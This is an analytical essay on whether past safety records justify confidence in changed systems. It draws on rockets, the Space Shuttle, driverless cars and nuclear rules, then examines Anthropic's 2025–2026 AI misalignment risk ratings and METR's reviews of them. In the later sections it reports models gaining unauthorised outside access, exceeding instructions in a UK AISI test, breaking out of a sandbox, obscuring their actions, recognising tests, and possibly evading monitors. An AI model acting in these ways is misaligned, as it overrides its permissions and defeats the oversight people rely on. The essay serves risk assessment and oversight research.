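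The conditions of use must also carry over. Engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, which tracks the rocket's motion, in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), the initial version of Ariane 5's control system had a 100% probability of destroying the rocket.

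If the new conditions are probably no harder than the old ones, old evidence can replace some new testing, but each old test counts for much less than a new one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the developer can be 84.4% confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as another 120 summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less. The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

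### How far can past safety support future use?

Aircraft makers face a similar difficulty when they introduce a new type. A new type might make about a thousand test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights by the time of *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). No test programme can support a prediction for that many flights. The paper suggests interpreting certification as confidence in only the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Safe operation in those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

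Bishop and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this idea for self-driving vehicles. Suppose engineers are 92% sure that the system has no fault that could cause an accident, and assume nothing about how dangerous it is if it does have one. A period without accidents then gives them at least 95% confidence that the vehicles will remain accident-free for five times as much further operation.

Five times as much operation does not mean five times as many years if the fleet is growing. When a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the period that past safety supports is

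(√(k + 1) − 1) × the time since production began

where k is the multiple for a fixed amount of operation. With k at 5, one year of safe operation supports about 1.45 more years. Use of an AI model can grow faster. If it has been doubling every six months and continues to do so, developers will use up the same allowance in about 15 months, no matter how many years of safe operation they already have.

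When the limit is low, the method also requires strong initial confidence that the system is safe. Suppose a developer wants to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 10⁻⁴ over a future period with as much use as the system has had so far. In the worst case, any dangerous fault had a 50% chance of staying hidden until now and has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next period. The chance of both is a quarter, so the estimated risk is only about four times smaller than the developer's initial doubt. The developer must therefore be at least 99.96% sure, before counting the safe record, that the system can't cause a catastrophe at all.

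All of this assumes the failure probability stays the same. Bishop and colleagues think this may be true for vehicles in factories and mines, whose engineers avoid changing safety-critical functions because each change undermines the confidence they have built up. For consumer cars with frequent upgrades, it is true only between upgrades. A manufacturer can count earlier driving as evidence if it convincingly shows that each change since then left the car at least as safe. An AI developer would need to show the same for each new model, and its users would also have to keep using the models in similar ways.

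### The Space Shuttle, as NASA saw it and in hindsight

NASA kept the same shuttle design for 30 years and still misjudged how its risk was changing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's director of shuttle operations says that before *Challenger* was lost in 1986, the agency put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 10,000. According to a press report on collectSPACE, managers put it at one in 100,000 and engineers at closer to one in 100.

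Many at NASA distrusted such calculations altogether. Its former head of reliability said "Statistics don't count for anything" in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

After 30 years of flights, NASA used its latest risk model to calculate what the risk had been at each stage. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, describes the analysis, and Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compare its results with earlier predictions:

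| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| Managers before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers before *Challenger* | About 1 in 100 |
| Study just after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 |
| Study in 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Hindsight, first flight | 1 in 12 (Benjamin and colleagues) or 1 in 9 (collectSPACE) |
| Hindsight, flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 (collectSPACE) |

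*Challenger* broke up on the 25th space shuttle flight. By the rule of three, the 24 safe flights before it showed only that the risk of losing a shuttle was probably below about one in eight per flight. That record was consistent with the risk calculated in hindsight, though somewhat lucky. If the risk was one in ten per flight, the shuttles had about an 8% chance of completing all 24.

The hindsight figures are also estimates and may be too high. The figures on collectSPACE imply between two and three losses in the first 25 flights, while NASA lost one shuttle. That difference could easily be due to chance. Either way, the managers' figures were wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

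The shuttle's risk changed in steps rather than falling steadily with experience. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed the main sources of risk. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* lowered the risk by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive. More pieces of debris then struck the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%. Foam from the tank punctured *Columbia*'s wing in 2003, and hot gas entered through the hole as the shuttle returned to Earth. The changes NASA made after this accident lowered the risk by about 35%.

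NASA did not intend the foam change to affect safety, and the many safe flights before it were poor evidence about the altered tank. An AI developer might similarly retrain a model to be cheaper or more polite and unintentionally change its behaviour in other ways. The developer could easily miss such a side effect if only a jump in computation or test scores triggered a new assessment.

A good risk model would have helped NASA but would not have revealed the whole danger. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that before the 25th Shuttle flight the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have found, mainly because of hazards that only the two accidents made clear. Williams, Ross and Nieberding point out in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that assessments made about a dozen years after the first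 launch were still many times too optimistic. They blame much of this optimism on a focus on hardware, because human mistakes usually cause launch failures.

### Waymo's miles come from many versions

Unlike NASA, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has a long record of use and changes its software often. It reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over its first 57 million or so driverless miles, but more than one version of the software drove those miles.

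A pooled record like this answers the question of how safe the service has been. It can be misleading about the version on the road today. Suppose a fleet drove 90 million miles with 0.5 injury crashes per million, and then a faulty update raised the rate to 2 per million for the next 10 million miles. The pooled rate is

(45 + 20) ÷ 100 = 0.65 per million miles

If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, the fleet as a whole looks safer than they are, even though its current software is twice as dangerous as they are.

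The company in this example could notice the problem by examining each version separately. At the old rate, it would expect five injury crashes in 10 million miles, but it had 20. Deaths are much rarer, so an increase in them is harder to notice. If the old software caused one death per 100 million miles and an update tripled that rate, the fleet would still have about a 74% chance of driving the next 10 million miles without a death.

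After an update, people can measure whether frequent harms have become more common, but the rarest harms may not occur at all before the next update. AI developers can likewise compare the rates of ordinary misbehaviour between two models within days, but they will not see a change in the risk of a catastrophe in their incident records. They can use the frequent behaviour as a warning sign only if it is related to that risk. For example, a model that lies less often about its tool use may be no less helpful to a terrorist than the model it replaced.

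### Rules for judging a change

American nuclear regulators have a numerical rule for changes to a plant. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, looks at both the increase in core damage frequency and the total:

| Increase per reactor-year | How the NRC normally treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 10⁻⁶ | Considers it, unless there are signs that the plant's total is well above 10⁻⁴ |
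| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| More than 10⁻⁵ | Does not consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. A plant must also keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, however low its calculated risk. Operators must consider earlier changes too, because otherwise twenty increases just under 10⁻⁶ could together add almost 2×10⁻⁵.

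The same numbers would stop the model line whose risk triples every six months a year sooner than a limit on the total alone. The first two replacements add 2×10⁻⁶ and 6×10⁻⁶ to the annual risk, which the rule permits. The third, after 18 months, adds 1.8×10⁻⁵ and fails, although the total is only 2.7×10⁻⁵. A regulator would then have time to examine the trend before the risk reached 10⁻⁴.

The rule works for reactors because an operator can change one pump in the plant's risk model and keep the rest the same. Many errors in the model affect the risk estimates before and after the change equally, so they cancel when the operator subtracts one estimate from the other. No comparable model exists for an AI system, and after a training run there is no list of the parts that stayed the same.

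The EU Code of Practice instead relies on a comparison with an earlier model. A provider can skip some of the usual evaluation work, such as independent external evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios, score more than negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, or differ in any known way that could foreseeably increase the risk.

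This is a "no worse" claim like those Littlewood and colleagues analysed, but without a stated confidence. It suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A more capable successor should fail the benchmark condition and go through the full process. The weak point is the reference model, because any danger missed in its assessment carries over to every model that relies on it.

The Code also requires providers to update their reports when they have reason to believe that a material change has undermined their justification. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but not if a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. In that case, a provider would have to notice by other means that attackers had become more numerous or better equipped.

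Developers and regulators can choose among several triggers for a new assessment, and each misses some changes:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More training computation | Large new training runs | Better training methods, new tools and wider use |
| Higher scores on capability tests | Improvements in the abilities tested | Other abilities, and changes in a model's goals |
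| A change in deployment | New users, tools, permissions or safeguards | Changes in the outside world |
| Elapsed time | Gradual changes of any kind | Sudden changes between two assessments |
| An incident | Safeguards that have failed in practice | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident |

Anthropic's 2025 policy used both computation and elapsed time as triggers for a new assessment. Using whichever trigger comes first is better than relying on one, but a new jailbreak that appeared a week after the assessment would have set off neither.

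### Expiry dates and safety margins

With an expiry date, a developer would lose its permission to operate unless it produced a new estimate. The developer would have to show that its old assessment is still valid, whereas at present the assessment can remain in place until someone shows that it is out of date. This would be most useful for changes outside the company, because no training run or product launch would prompt the developer to consider them.

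The right date depends on how fast the risk might grow. If new releases and wider use make a developer's total rate triple every six months, the time until it reaches the limit is

6 months × ln(limit ÷ present rate) ÷ ln 3

With a present rate of 10⁻⁵ and a limit of 10⁻⁴, this comes to about 12.6 months. If the rate instead grows tenfold every six months, it reaches the limit in six months. A regulator that doesn't know the growth rate could start with short periods between assessments and lengthen them as successive assessments agree. But very short periods encourage superficial assessments, because they leave no time for slow laboratory trials.

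A safety margin requires today's model to be far enough below the risk limit that its successor might still comply. A developer that expects the next generation to triple the risk would have to keep the present estimate below a third of the limit. It might need an even larger margin to allow for dangers that nobody has identified yet.

Benjamin and colleagues use the history of rockets and reactors to suggest how large that second factor should be. They compared the total risk early in a programme with the part that engineers understood at the time. The ratio was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, five for the shuttle, three for the American Atlas, and between four and ten for nuclear reactors.

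The American Delta rocket had a ratio of about one. Its engineers started from the Thor rocket, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Evidence about the old system carried over well because the new one kept much of its design and the failures had shown what to fix. Across the programmes in the study, the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers corrected each hidden problem they found. An AI developer can learn this way from minor failures and near misses, but no regulator would accept several catastrophes in order to find the hidden causes of the next one.

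With a limit of 10⁻⁴, a factor of three for the next generation and a factor of five for hidden risks, the present estimate would have to be below

10⁻⁴ ÷ (3 × 5) ≈ 6.7×10⁻⁶ per year

If the next generation multiplied the risk by ten instead of three, the successor to a model exactly at this level would have a risk of 3.3×10⁻⁴, more than three times the limit. So a margin covers forecasting errors only up to a size chosen in advance. Unlike an expiry date alone, it does give the developer time to assess the successor before releasing it.

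For an open-weight model, the developer has to rely on the margin alone, because an expiry date can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. The margin set at release would have to cover every later improvement in the tools, retraining methods and other models that people might combine with it.

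## How did one developer's risk ratings change as its models changed?

Anthropic's published risk ratings show how one developer has dealt with this problem. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, six times:

| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot report) | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
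| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "Low", which Anthropic described as unchanged |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | "Low" |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | "Low" |

The feared event is mostly sabotage inside an organisation, which may injure nobody at first but makes a later catastrophe more likely.

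### Is there a number behind the words?

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) does not express the risk as a probability. Anthropic (2025) explained that its staff did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise estimate. There was also no limit to compare an estimate with. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues write that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be at some level set in advance, when they were only describing the risk as they saw it.

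In February, Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk from its activities as a whole. It rated the risks from sabotage by models and from the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

The definition of sabotage does include one number. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least about 50% in relative terms, such as from 2% to 3%. This figure describes how bad successful sabotage would be, so calculating the resulting risk also requires the starting likelihood and the probability of sabotage.

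The definition also changed between reports. In February it included innocent mistakes that models make in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, excluded honest mistakes and lowered the harm threshold from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful". It also left out harm through outside customers, because only a few of them had access to Mythos Preview. The lower threshold widens the definition and the two exclusions narrow it, so even the comparison with "previous models" is inexact.

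In June, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Mythos 5 that its assessment "remains that risk is low", although the rating had been "very low" two months earlier. Anthropic may have been using "low" loosely, since the February report also summed up all four risks as "low" even though it rated three of them "very low".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" in the August report because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The company acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November.

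### How the August report divides the risk

In August, Anthropic also wrote out its reasoning as a formula for the first time in this series. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is

chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm from it × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

Anthropic applied this to three kinds. Some misalignment is already known, because staff have seen examples of it. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only with particular inputs. The values in the formula are verbal:

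| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

The formula covers eight routes to harm and is limited to misalignment that arises by accident during training. Anthropic argues separately, with less support, that its list of routes is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The argument about the list amounts to saying that staff looked hard for other routes, and it is usually difficult to rule out pathways that nobody has thought of.

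Anthropic trusts its safeguards least in the case of pervasive misalignment, so the rating depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments. Experience with earlier models and tests of the new models' behaviour each suggest that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and an examination of how Anthropic trained the new models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

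Four moderately strong arguments can combine into a very strong one if they are independent. If an assessor starts with even odds that a model is misaligned in this way, and each argument lowers the odds by a factor of five, the four together lower them by a factor of 625, to a probability of about 0.16%.

But most of the arguments assume that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the methods people use to test and oversee them. Anthropic lists this assumption as its first claim. A clean test or a year of use without signs of a hidden goal is good evidence if models lack these abilities, but much weaker evidence if they have them.

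Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models do have strong covert capabilities, and that in this case all four arguments together lower the probability of hidden misalignment only from 50% to 20%. The overall probability is then

0.9 × 0.0016 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, thirteen times the first answer. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the first claim is wrong. The August report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude itself, and that review is reassuring only if the first claim holds.

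The argument about safeguards depends on the same claim. For reversible harm, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them where monitors can see them, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If monitors have an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one out of ten. Irreversible harm might take only one attempt, so it needs a separate argument. A model that knew where the monitors were could also make all ten attempts elsewhere.

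Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in its list of limitations. The first is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Others are that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that abilities and behaviour may change suddenly as models grow.

### The argument from similar earlier models

Anthropic listed circumstances that would cast doubt on the pilot's claim to cover later models. A successor would need a new look if, for example:

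- its reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) used at least five times as many attempts as the last covered model, or its earlier training brought gains worth a fivefold increase in computation
- its reasoning improved on Opus 4's by as much as three months of progress at the pace of early 2025
- a new method let it fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any test of its ability to commit sabotage
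- it worked in a setting relevant to one of the routes to harm where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it did

These numerical limits on change are more precise than anything in the ratings. Anthropic measures the fivefold limit from the last covered model, so three successive fourfold increases would pass, although together they amount to a 64-fold increase. It measures the limit on reasoning from Opus 4 itself, which would prevent this kind of drift.

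The assessment of a new model could reuse the structure of the old argument and some background evidence, but not the test results. Anthropic expected even small amounts of further training to change a model's alignment, so it would have to repeat at least part of the alignment tests for nearly every new model. The exception was a minor patch that used less than 5% of the computation of the original fine-tuning.

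The narrow scope excluded Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released before it published the pilot. Late in METR's review, these models had shown signs of recognising tests. Anthropic took this as a warning that near-future models might be able to subvert its alignment tests.

The background evidence came from Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4. Anthropic had used Sonnet 3.7 widely and had seen no major change in its behaviour between testing and deployment. If the training process tended to produce models that behaved well only in tests, some difference should have appeared in deployment. Opus 4 was trained similarly on a moderately larger scale, so Anthropic took the result as partial reassurance about Opus 4. The February report has a similar appendix on Opus 4.6.

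Mythos Preview weakened this argument in April, because the gap in capability between it and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. Anthropic said it now gave the argument "less overall weight". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the argument weak and notes that Anthropic more or less agreed.

The jump in capability weakened the evidence from earlier models in two ways. A much more capable model may have different tendencies, and it may be better at hiding them. Anthropic trusted the clean record of its earlier models because it thought that models up to the level of Opus 4.6 could not have hidden a dangerous goal for months. Even a long record can't show that Mythos Preview would also fail to hide one. Anthropic also had limited confidence that the results of its experiments on misaligned training applied to Mythos Preview, because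 it had run them on the much weaker Sonnet 4 models.

Anthropic's descriptions of its models' abilities changed quickly. The pilot had relied partly on Opus 4 being unreliable when it worked independently for more than tens of minutes. By February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "highly capable, though not fully reliable" at tasks that would take a specialist hours, and by April it gave the task length for Mythos Preview as "hours or days". In the pilot, Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide evidence of its actions on complex tasks. In April, it reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, obscured what they were doing.

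Anthropic nevertheless considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that a better-aligned model can still pose more risk if it is also more capable, because it can do more harm when its alignment fails. If a new model attempts harmful actions half as often as the old one but is five times as likely to succeed, the risk is 2.5 times as high.

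Experience with earlier models is still the first of Anthropic's four arguments in the August report. It is reasonable to count this experience as some evidence, but, as with Littlewood and colleagues' replaced safety systems, the old record can't show that the new system is no worse.

### Ratings that changed without a new model

In 2026, Anthropic revised one of its risk assessments even though the models had not changed. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests, that went unnoticed for eleven months. After discovering it, Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, which had been "very low but not negligible", towards higher risk. The company thus learned months later that the risk in February had been higher than it thought.

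Even a small gap in filtering can matter. Suppose filters miss 1% of the dangerous requests they examine, and a fault lets 2% of all traffic bypass them. If attackers use the unfiltered route no more than anyone else does, the share of dangerous requests that gets through rises from 1% to about 3%. The share would be higher if attackers found the gap, because they would send all their requests through it.

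The record of incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test in January 2026. The February report on Opus 4.6 could not take this into account, because Anthropic found the incident only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

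The August rating was provisional for a similar reason. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, states that this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

According to rud.is, Anthropic could also no longer use its best task-based tests of automated research to show that the risk was low, because models scored too close to the maximum, as they had on the quick biology tests. In February, Anthropic had already said that it hoped to develop new methods as the old ones became saturated in this way.

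In April, Anthropic also reported errors in how it trained, monitored, tested and secured its models. It did not think these posed a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August disclosures moderately reassuring, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. The disclosures are a fair reason to trust Anthropic's candour, but also to expect that other faults remain undiscovered, which would make the next rating too low as well.

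### Where METR agreed, and why

METR accepted the pilot's overall conclusion but agreed only "mostly" with two of the three main claims about Opus 4. It mainly objected that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident that monitors would notice such reasoning. Anthropic had acknowledged that its training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning.

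METR still considered significant hidden reasoning of this kind unlikely, based on experience with previous models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. It thought that elaborate and expensive software built around the model might let Opus 4 do hour-long tasks reliably, but that dangerous sabotage would require far more ability.

The review improved the argument. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's points.

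In March 2026 METR reviewed two successive versions of a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR again judged the risk low, but was concerned that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the results and that some misbehaviour had gone undetected. The January incident, which came to light five months later, suggests that the concern about undetected misbehaviour was justified.

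METR (2026) was more critical of the February report's section on automated research, saying in a May review that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low". In its later review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of July 2026, which is a weaker claim than "very low".

The most important review for the misalignment rating came in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that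 Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR and Anthropic chose the same word for partly different reasons. A more capable successor may be nearly as safe if alignment training and monitoring keep the risk low and it has the same protections. But if the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it will rise as soon as they are, and developers are working to make them more capable.

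External reviews can also add less evidence than they appear to. For the pilot, METR saw non-public material, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. But Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. A review like this can expose bad reasoning, but it will usually repeat any factual errors or omissions in the report.

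Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people discuss "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety as if the science were more advanced than it is. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to seize control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. If she is right, no one can currently provide a confident annual estimate.

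### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead examines the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It focuses on "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without their company's permission or control. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes the exercise as periodic and not tied to any model's release. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

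This approach suits the danger better than a report on one model, because an agent's chance of escaping control depends on the company's monitoring, security and permissions as well as on the model, and a company may run several models at once. Reports on each public release could also miss a developer's most dangerous system. Anthropic, for example, did not plan to release Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic's risk reports have covered internal models since February 2026, but each still concentrates on one or two of them. It is also easier to compare four companies when one outside assessor asks them the same questions than when four reports use different definitions.

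Assessing the company does not stop an assessment from ageing. METR published the Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, two months after its observation period ended, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in between. The reports on particular models had similar delays:

| Assessment | Date of the evidence | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 days |
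| Anthropic's August report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 30 days |
| METR's review of its misalignment section | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 days |
| METR's review of its automated research section | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |

Outside reviewers finished checking the assessment of July's models four days before Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to customers.

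### What a change of word can show

If "very low" and "low" have stable meanings, the change in August shows that Anthropic thought the risk had increased, or that it had become less sure that the risk was very low. The words don't show by how much. If, for example, "very low" meant an annual probability below 10⁻⁴ and "low" meant 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², a rise from 10⁻⁶ to 9×10⁻⁵ would multiply the risk by 90 without changing the rating. A further rise of less than a quarter, to 1.1×10⁻⁴, would change the rating to "low".

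In its April wording, Anthropic added "higher than for previous models", which revealed an increase that the rating alone would have hidden. But "higher" could mean 10% higher or ten times higher, and a regulator with a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year would need to know which.

Readers have also confused "low" with "very low". METR's review of the pilot describes the risk from Opus 4 as "low" in one place and "very low" in another. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the risk from Opus 4.6 as low but not negligible, although Anthropic's report on that model rated it "very low". rud.is writes that the August rating for automated research "stays at" low, although February's was "very low". A regulator can't rely on the word "very" to signal a change in probability when careful readers drop it without noticing.

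A rating can stay the same while the evidence changes greatly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, and in most of them models could complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

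That thirteenfold fall between two models with the same rating might mean that the risk fell substantially while staying within the range Anthropic calls "low". But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, except its twin, Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A "low" rating is compatible with the better result and the greater doubt about it roughly cancelling out, or with one far outweighing the other.

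thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk remained low, but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. On biological weapons, he wants to know what test result would have been high enough to cross the next threshold. He disputes the company's judgement on automated research more firmly, because there he has a number to use. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. The estimate is rough and concerns a somewhat different model, but both sides can at least say what evidence would settle the disagreement.
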